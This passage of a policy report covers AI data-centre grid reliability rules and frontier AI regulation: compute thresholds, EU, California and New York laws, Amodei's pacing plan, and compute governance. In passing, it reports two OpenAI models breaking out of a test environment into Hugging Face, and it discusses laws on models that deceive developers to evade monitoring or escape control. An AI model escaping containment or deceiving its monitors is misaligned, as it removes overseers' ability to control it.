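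PJM has described the danger in different ways. In August it said the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts". In November, when asking FERC to approve new rules, it said the unexpected transfers had "posed serious threats". These statements are compatible, since operators can handle one dangerous event well and still have little margin for a bigger one. The July loss equalled about 60% of the combined peak demand of the two data-centre clusters involved. A similar fault could therefore remove more demand, and it might come when fewer generators can reduce their output.

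Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, argued that the data centres had disconnected too early after a fault that the grid had handled correctly. Bernabeu compared them with wind and solar plants, whose electronics, according to PJM, had also once disconnected during minor disturbances. In 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines to keep those plants connected. The comparison is good evidence that grid engineers recognised the problem because they had seen it before, but the voluntary guidelines show that recognising a problem does not always lead to a binding rule.

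### How training swings differ

The rapid power swings that ITIF described, which occur when chips work and pause in unison, are a separate problem. They start inside the data centre while the grid is operating normally. Each swing is tiny compared with the loss of 3,800 megawatts, but swings can recur throughout a long training run, and at some frequencies they can reinforce oscillations in the grid.

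The remedies also differ. A data-centre owner can reduce the risk of a mass disconnection by changing UPS settings or buying equipment that tolerates brief voltage dips. To smooth out a training run's power demand, the owner needs batteries that absorb the swings, or the developer needs software that keeps the chips busy during pauses. A site that stays connected through every fault could still put repeated stress on the local network if its demand keeps swinging.

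Regulators have done less about these swings so far. NERC has told grid planners to ask how quickly each site's demand can rise or fall and whether the site does training or inference. PJM says it will develop limits on how fast demand can change, but its November proposal covers only sites' ability to stay connected.

### From advice to binding standards

NERC first tried advice. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert, which recommended ways for grid companies to study and connect large users of electricity. The replies showed that they generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with data centres. On 4 May 2026 NERC followed with a Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which asked them to take seven actions:

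1. Collect detailed electrical data from data centres, including their UPS settings and what they use their computers for.
2. Work out how much demand could disappear at once and which areas would become unstable.
3. Review a site again if it grows, changes its electrical equipment or switches to a very different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test sites before they start work, at full load and at no load where possible.
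5. Correct weaknesses on the grid's side that could cut off customers during routine faults, and help data centres to stay connected.
6. Install recorders that capture how data centres behave during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data-centre operators and give them instructions in an emergency.

The alert had two serious limits. It went to the companies that plan and run the grid, because data centres were not yet on NERC's register. Recipients had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC told them they would face no penalties for not taking the actions.

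The fifth action was also weaker than it looked. NERC wanted grid companies to prevent routine faults from cutting off customers, but it excluded reductions that customers initiate themselves, which is how it had classified the 2024 loss. For such losses, NERC's only request in the alert was that grid companies work with data centres "where possible" on staying connected.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for computational loads by 31 December. NERC already intended to file by then, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The order let NERC define these loads, and NERC had proposed to cover electricity demand from equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. FERC also expected changes to the register by the end of the year, and gave NERC until 1 March 2027 to present a plan for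 further standards.

The July disturbance added to the pressure. On 13 August, NERC's chief executive wrote to the heads of industry companies, urging them to help the standards pass on the first ballot, according to *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The final ballot succeeded by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November, ahead of the deadline (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

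Industry voters know the equipment and can spot a requirement that would not work. But some of them also have to pay for compliance, and Ampyx Cyber advised potentially affected companies to join the ballot pool so that they could vote. FERC's power to order a standard and reject an inadequate one is therefore an important check on the vote.

### What the first standards require

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes three new standards as they stood in August, before the ballots. The standards draw heavily on existing rules for power plants and transmission lines. NERC could adapt tested language instead of inventing a system from scratch, which is the main practical advantage of using an established regulator.

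The first standard, on connection, would require grid planners to study each new site and its owner to supply an electrical model showing when the site disconnects and how it recovers. Owners would update this information at least every 13 months and whenever the site changed significantly. They would also have to show that the model matched the installed equipment.

The second covers daily operation. Owners would have to give grid operators the data they need and follow their instructions, and site operators would have to maintain a working line of communication. The third would require equipment that records disturbances and a process for coordinating the protective settings of the data centre and the grid.

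These measures would fill some of the gaps in knowledge that made the 2024 loss a surprise. With accurate models, planners could estimate how much demand a fault might remove and keep enough flexible generation ready. Recorders would help investigators find out why a site left the grid, and operators could stop thousands of megawatts of demand from returning at once.

But none of these duties directly requires a data centre to stay connected. A voltage dip can end in a twentieth of a second, long before an operator could make a telephone call. The first phase sets no minimum standard for ride-through, a facility's ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. NERC expects to address ride-through in 2027.

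NERC is delaying because it wants the first phase to contain basic requirements that it could finish in 2026. Data centres use many combinations of equipment, so a careless technical limit could be expensive or impossible for some to meet. Specialists have already drafted a minimum level of performance, and Meier's presentation lists ride-through as a high priority. Even so, NERC will not address the behaviour that caused the largest losses until the second phase.

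### What the higher threshold leaves out

In April 2026 NERC proposed to register sites that used at least 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kilovolts or more and had more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. After comments, NERC (2026) published a revised plan on 19 August that raised the minimums to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, with separate registrations for a site's owner and operator. Walton reports the same two minimums in the version that passed the final ballot.

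The change removes sites of 20 to 50 megawatts and larger sites that connect at less than 100 kilovolts. This could matter because a voltage dip affects small and large sites alike. Thirty neighbouring data centres of 49 megawatts each would fall below the threshold, but together they could shed almost as much demand as the grid lost in July 2024.

There is a reasonable case for the higher limit. Each registration creates work for NERC, the local grid company and the data centre, and the biggest AI campuses are more than ten times the limit. NERC also counts a group of buildings as one site even if it has several grid connections, so an owner cannot avoid registration by splitting a campus between several power lines. The limit would be easier to judge if NERC published how much of the demand in each data-centre cluster comes from sites below it. A regional exception for dense clusters, such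 as those in Northern Virginia, could cover the riskiest small sites without registering every small site in the country.

Another gap is that NERC's definition excludes campuses that generate all their own power, because it includes only sites whose electricity comes through equipment connected to the high-voltage grid. A fully separate campus cannot disturb that grid, so excluding it makes sense for reliability. But the exclusion also exempts it from the duties to share data and keep records. Some of the largest proposed campuses would run their own off-grid supply, so grid regulation gives the government an incomplete view of AI infrastructure.

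Problems may also arise when an AI developer rents its site. The developer's software determines how quickly power use rises and falls during training, while the site's owner may control the UPS but have little say over the training run. Contracts will need to specify which company must change its equipment or software when the grid operator objects.

### Texas and PJM move first

Texas has gone further than NERC on ride-through. Its utility commission voted 5–0 to require large data centres and cryptocurrency mines to stay online during temporary disturbances, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. The rule applies in the territory of ERCOT, which handles about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Regulators could order a data centre to disconnect if it trips offline during a disturbance.

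The threat of disconnection gives owners a strong reason to comply, since a data centre earns little while its computers are idle, but it also explains their objections. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reported earlier in the process that supporters of the industry had told regulators that redesigning facilities would take years and cost billions of dollars. Some changes may be as simple as new settings, while others could require new power equipment. Either kind is cheaper to make before a building opens, so every year without a rule adds to the eventual cost.

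PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through rule to FERC on 16 November. It would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting. Existing sites would have a year from that date, and sites that start commercial operation later would have a year from when they open.

PJM says its rule would have reduced the effects of the July disturbance if data centres had been following it. This is plausible, because the rule addresses the sudden disconnection itself. But PJM will not know how well the rule works until faults occur on the grid while the new requirements are in force. The table shows the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

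| Measure | Sites covered | Minimum ride-through? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's first standards | 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or more | No | Awaiting FERC's approval |
| NERC's further standards | To be decided | Expected | Plan due by 1 March 2027 |
| PJM's proposal | 50 MW or more | Yes | Awaiting FERC's approval |
| Texas rule | Large computational loads in ERCOT | Yes | Approved by the state commission |

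Regional rules have let Texas and PJM act before NERC has finished a national standard. Regions can also fit requirements to local conditions, which matters because a dense cluster in Virginia is more dangerous than an isolated site elsewhere. But owners with sites in several regions may face different tests. NERC's specialists propose a national minimum that regions could strengthen where their own studies show a need, which would keep most of the benefits of both regional and national rules.

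### Pressure to connect data centres faster

A more serious objection to relying on FERC is that it has to speed up the expansion whose effects it is trying to control. In October 2025 the US energy secretary told FERC to consider reforms that would connect large users to the transmission system in a timely and orderly way. In June 2026 FERC voted unanimously to make all six regional grid operators under its authority justify or rewrite their rules for large loads, according to POWER Magazine's *T&D Power Direct*. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the decision fell short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

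Five of the operators had submitted extensive reforms by mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules under which data centres would bring their own generating capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

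Faster connection need not make the grid less safe. A long queue may result from poor administration rather than careful study, and a joint review could show how a new data centre and a new power plant affect each other. A grid operator also has the most influence during the connection process, because a company that wants power quickly has a strong reason to accept a ride-through test as a condition of connecting. PJM's proposal would use that influence.

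The danger is that new data centres will connect before the requirements for them take effect. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computational load and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. If the full amount arrived evenly over four years, each year would add 7.5 gigawatts, nearly twice the demand lost on 22 July. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, said the requirements need to be in place "before the load comes on the system". FERC could reduce the conflict between its two jobs by approving faster connections only for sites that meet a ride-through standard, including in regions that have not yet written one.

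FERC's record so far gives some support to both sides. It used the debate about faster connections to collect evidence on reliability, and then set NERC a firm deadline. But its orders to speed up connections came a month before its order on reliability standards, and those standards will at first require data centres only to explain how they respond to a fault, not to improve their response. FERC's decisions on the November filings will be a fairer test of its priorities than the orders.

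### What grid rules cannot reach

Even a very good grid standard would not cover what the computers are used for. NERC wants to know whether a site trains AI models only because training affects the site's electrical behaviour. A cryptocurrency mine and a data centre that trains a model with dangerous hacking abilities fall into the same category if they draw power in the same way.

Power use is also a poor substitute for testing the model. By Epoch AI's ratios, the ten thousand H100s that could cross the threshold in the draft bill Sacks criticised would need at most about 24 megawatts, less than half of NERC's proposed minimum. A much larger site might run only low-risk software, such as a recommendation system.

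Supporters can fairly reply that specialised regulation should work this way. Grid engineers would be badly placed to assess an AI model, and other regulators can deal with AI in medicine or finance while NERC deals with voltage. But this division of labour needs a competent authority for each serious risk. No US federal agency has powers over dangerous abilities in AI models comparable to those in section 215, which let FERC turn NERC's investigations into an order with a deadline.

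## The case for duties on developers that rise with computing power and capability

Supporters of duties on developers want to close the gap in the US government's powers over AI models. They argue that the gravest risks of the AI expansion come from models, which may help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on their own or escape their developer's control. They therefore want the companies that train such models to have legal duties that increase with the models' computing power and capability. A small developer might have no duties, while the developer of the world's most capable model might have to accept outside testing and give the government the power to stop its work.

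*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the main reason for placing the duties on developers. How easily someone can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people keep control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong, and customers can do little about either risk.

Some dangers also appear before there are any customers to regulate. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Rules for the banks or hospitals that use AI would not have covered that incident.

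### How to measure a training run

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer has to plan and pay for a training run in advance, and so knows roughly how large it will be before the model exists. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, and the active ones are those that work on any given token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

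The 6 is roughly the number of operations that each active parameter needs for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards from the error to work out how to adjust the parameter, which takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but 4% below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

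The developer could still cross California's threshold later, because the state's 2025 law, SB 53, also counts any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that follows the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Just over 4 × 10²⁴ further operations would bring the model under the law. The formula also leaves out some of the computation used to process long texts, so a developer this close to the threshold would need proper records instead of an estimate.

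As data centres grow, more developers will be able to cross these thresholds. If ten thousand H100 chips can reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, a hundred thousand can reach 10²⁶ in the same time. The larger cluster would need about 174 megawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's ratios, and each of the five largest AI sites has more than three times that. The thresholds apply to the training run, so a developer can't avoid them by renting computers or spreading the work across several sites.

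### The European, Californian and New York laws

Of the three laws, the EU's AI Act sets the lowest computing threshold and gives its regulator the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size.

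| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Publication | Summary of training data | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
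| Testing | Evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
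| Status in early December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

European developers of models with systemic risk must also reduce the risks they find and protect the model and its hardware against attack. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, official guidelines count a serious breach of a model's physical infrastructure among the incidents that developers must report. This is one of the few places where a law about models also covers data centre security.

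These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

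California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its models, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Breaking a promise in the framework violates the law, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a developer must promise.

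New York's law originally identified large developers by how much they spent on compute, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the compute-spending test with the revenue test and lowered the penalties.

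New York's version is stricter in most other respects. Large developers have to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, file a statement of ownership every two years and pay for the office that supervises them. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California protects whistleblowers more. It bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous reporting channel.

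Both states define a reportable incident very narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model, or a loss of control over one, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore fall outside both laws. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because a stolen model is most worth reporting before anyone uses it to cause harm.

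### Attempts to override the states

Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Trump administration opposes the spread of state laws, and on 11 December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge any that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge New York's law. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; a court has to strike the law down or Congress has to override it.

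The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. In return, it offered twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

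The same week, a frontier developer proposed that Congress copy the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then bar states from regulating the same matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The proposal would spare companies from following several similar laws, but it would also set a national standard that requires no outside testing and that no state could raise.

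Anthropic took a different position that month, arguing that state rules should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as the company's own proposals (Quartz (2026)). In November Amodei went further and called for a federal law setting minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton (2026)) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled by then. So California's law remained in force in early December, and New York's was due to take effect on schedule.

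### Thresholds based on capability

A compute threshold identifies companies that train very large models, but it is a poor measure of what a finished model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some without. If the model's help brought novices close to an expert's standard, the developer would have to tighten its security or withhold the model.

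SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to define such thresholds, test models against them and apply safeguards according to the results. The laws specify the harm that the thresholds should address: an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
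- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Within those limits, each developer decides how capable is too capable.

Many proposals combine the two kinds of threshold, using compute to decide who must test and capability to decide what must happen next. This helps because the two measures have different weaknesses. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but nobody can measure it before training, and a test may miss an ability that a better prompt or tool would reveal. Developers can calculate compute in advance, but experts disagree about how well it predicts danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

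SB 53 also lists criteria for the state to consider when it revises its definitions. Developers should preferably be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify this. Compute meets these criteria much better than capability does, which is a good reason to keep using it to decide which developers the law covers, even if lawmakers distrust it as a measure of risk.

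It is harder to decide who should set the capability thresholds. AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But that approach lets a developer write a lenient framework and comply with it fully. A New York bill, in committee since May 2026, would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (LegiList's *S 10456* (2026)). Developers could still use different methods, but the standards would rule out the most lenient frameworks.

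### Amodei's plan

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the head of a company it would regulate. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should also slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The November essay turns these ideas into five principles for a federal law:

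1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began to train it or to use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as its employees.
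4. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could extend the period.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their abilities.

The principles in Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). They go well beyond the state laws, which mainly require a developer to explain and follow its own rules. Under the plan, someone outside the company could examine the evidence and say no. The duties would also start earlier, since much of the danger may arise while a model is still in internal use.

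The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Developers already use AI to write code and filter training data. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which models design their successors without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period would give evaluators time to study each model before it helped build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and still allows the new model to do safety and security research during that time.

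Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement in a model. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are the midpoints of very wide ranges and come from the group's own model of AI progress, so they indicate only the rough size of the effect.

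Amodei would apply the wait only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", whereas Lifland generously assumed that it covered every step. Under Amodei's wording, a developer could release improvements in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. Measuring each model against the last one to complete a wait would close most of this loophole.

Lifland supports the evaluators, the tests and the government's power to block models, but thinks the plan is too weak overall and would prefer to limit the compute that companies spend on AI research. Decisions to block a model will often be contentious because the science of risk assessment is immature. To address this, Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process. That can make decisions open and consistent, but it can't supply evidence that evaluators don't yet have.

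The plan's political prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

### Costs and incumbents

The state laws probably cost little for the companies they cover most fully. Legislators in California and New York noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so these companies were doing much of the work before the laws required it. Outside tests and resident evaluators would cost more. The waiting period would slow a company's research but need not delay sales, because it restricts only the use of a model to improve future ones.

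The cost of training gives some idea of who can afford these duties. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs roughly $140 million. A company that can pay that much can probably also pay for a safety report. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, which a much smaller company could afford. The objection that these duties cost too much is therefore stronger in Europe, where the law has no revenue test.

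Critics such as Sacks also fear that safety rules will protect large companies from competition. The revenue tests in California and New York are meant to prevent this, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. The text of SB 53 partly supports their view. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has to publish a basic report on each model and disclose critical incidents, and a startup controlled by a large company must count its parent's revenue. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face little risk of a fine.

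Under the revenue test, a new company could raise billions of dollars from investors, train one of the world's most powerful models before selling anything, and still escape the fullest duties because its revenue in the previous year was too low. New York's original test, based on spending on compute, would have dealt with such a company better. Legislators could restore that test with a high spending threshold, which would protect small firms without exempting rich ones that have no customers yet.

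### Enforcement

Even a well-drafted duty achieves little if the regulator can't tell when a company has broken it. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

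A small staff matters less when only a handful of companies train frontier models, and regulators can borrow expertise by licensing outside testers. Evaluators stationed inside the companies would help more, because they could compare what a company reports with what it does. Whistleblowers can make the same comparison at little public expense, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them. But none of these measures works well if the regulator lacks the staff to follow up on what it learns.

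Penalties are easier to fix. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU but only $1 million per violation in California, or 0.01% of revenue. The company might accept the California fine to release a model a month earlier. Anthropic's June proposals would instead tie penalties to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

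Even a recall order from the Commission can't retrieve the copies of a downloadable model that people already have. Almost all the benefit of regulating these models therefore has to come from tests before release, which a developer outside the regulator's reach may not run.

Laws based on compute also depend on an honest count of the operations in each training run. The developer keeps that count and has a reason to understate it when it is close to the legal threshold. The owner of the data centre often has independent evidence, such as how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but SB 53 does not require the owner to disclose it.

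## The case for regulating through chips and data centres

Compute governance means regulating AI development through chips and data centres. Its supporters would rely much more on evidence such as data-centre owners' rental records, because hardware is harder to hide than software and far harder to copy.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It identifies three uses for control over hardware: finding out who is developing advanced AI, steering computing power towards projects that benefit the public, and enforcing rules. Its 19 authors, who worked at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, disagreed about which tools would be desirable, so the paper mostly lists options rather than recommending a set of policies.

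Supporters of this approach want governments to act during training because nobody can recall a finished model once copies have spread. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large building, so officials have a much better chance of finding it.

### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from very few suppliers. Events since 2024 have strengthened some of these properties and weakened others.

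Large sites have become easier to detect. In 2024 the paper described AI supercomputers drawing up to dozens of megawatts. Colossus 2 now has 1,246 megawatts of IT power. But a satellite image does not show what the computers inside are doing.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can stop people from using a published algorithm, as the US government discovered in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their sites, so a few landlords could cut them off. However, a government can lose control of who uses a chip after it leaves the country, as has happened through smuggling and remote access.

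Measuring compute starts with counting chips and multiplying by their speed. This has become harder because developers now use several competing chip designs and a chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Outsiders can estimate compute well enough to identify the largest sites, but not well enough to determine whether a company is just above or below a legal threshold.

The supply chain for AI chips is still very narrow. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared. Chips from Google and Amazon have since become important alternatives, but all three companies still depend on TSMC and ASML. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls would give China a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain, like the one Huawei now relies on.

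The table shows how the main tools would work in the United States.

| Tool | Who provides information | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Cluster owners | Commerce Department | Revoked in 2025 |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers and resellers | Commerce Department | No general duty, but export rules require some checks |
| Licences for large sites abroad | Chip exporters and site operators | Commerce Department | Worldwide rule unenforced since May 2025 |
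| Disclosure before grid connection | Site owners | Grid companies, then an AI authority | Proposal only |
| Chip location checks | Chip companies | Commerce Department | In the annual defence bill |
| Export controls | Chip exporters | Commerce Department | In force, with tighter limits in the defence bill |

### Registers of large clusters

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the Commerce Department. The requirement initially covered machines in a single data centre, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second (Federal Register, 2023).

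An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold works out as

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of this size can perform that many in 29 days at 40% of its maximum speed, so the register covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month.

The order did not specify the precision at which companies should count operations, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would have been enough to reach the reporting threshold if companies counted 8-bit operations.

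The threshold was high when Biden set it. Colossus 1 was the first in Epoch AI's series of record-setting sites to reach 100,000 H100 equivalents, in September 2024. By the end of May 2026, more than 20 sites in its data had passed that size. Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 from July, or 11 times the threshold. A small government office could still manage a register of 20-odd sites, although it would need to revise the threshold as ordinary sites grew.

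The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey of AI developers in January 2024. That September it proposed requiring quarterly reports on clusters and models, including plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

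The register was easy to abolish because of its legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information about whether industry can support national defence. This avoided a vote in Congress, but it also let the next president end the programme by executive order.

The register also had two design gaps. First, owners had to report a cluster's location and size but not its tenants, so an entry for Colossus 1 would not have shown that Anthropic had moved in. Developers had to report their models separately, and officials would have had to match the two sets of records. Second, the register covered only clusters within a single data centre. Ten linked sites with 10,000 H100s each would have had the same computing power as a reportable cluster, but none would have had to report. Each would also be too small for NERC's new grid standards.

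### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud providers can supply the missing information about tenants. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a very large model. Foreign resellers would have had to pass on the same information, verify each foreign customer's identity, and keep records of names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. Banks make similar "know your customer" checks to detect money laundering.

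Providers already collect much of the information they would need to tell when a customer is training a model. They bill by the chip-hour, and they know which chips a customer rents and how the network connects them. Sastry and colleagues add that training and inference produce different network traffic, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. A provider could therefore identify a probable training run without reading the customer's files.

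A customer could rent from several providers, or through front companies, so that no provider saw the whole training run. The order's checks also covered only foreign customers. Providers earn money by accepting customers. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues want regulators to decide who may use the largest clusters, and providers only to enforce those decisions.

Export law now provides some of this oversight. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which found that US regulators increasingly expect companies to act on a "high probability" that someone will divert or misuse their technology. A customer's signed assurance may not be enough if other facts look suspicious. But these checks are designed to keep technology from restricted users, so a US company training a dangerous model at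 home could easily pass them.

### Licences and public land

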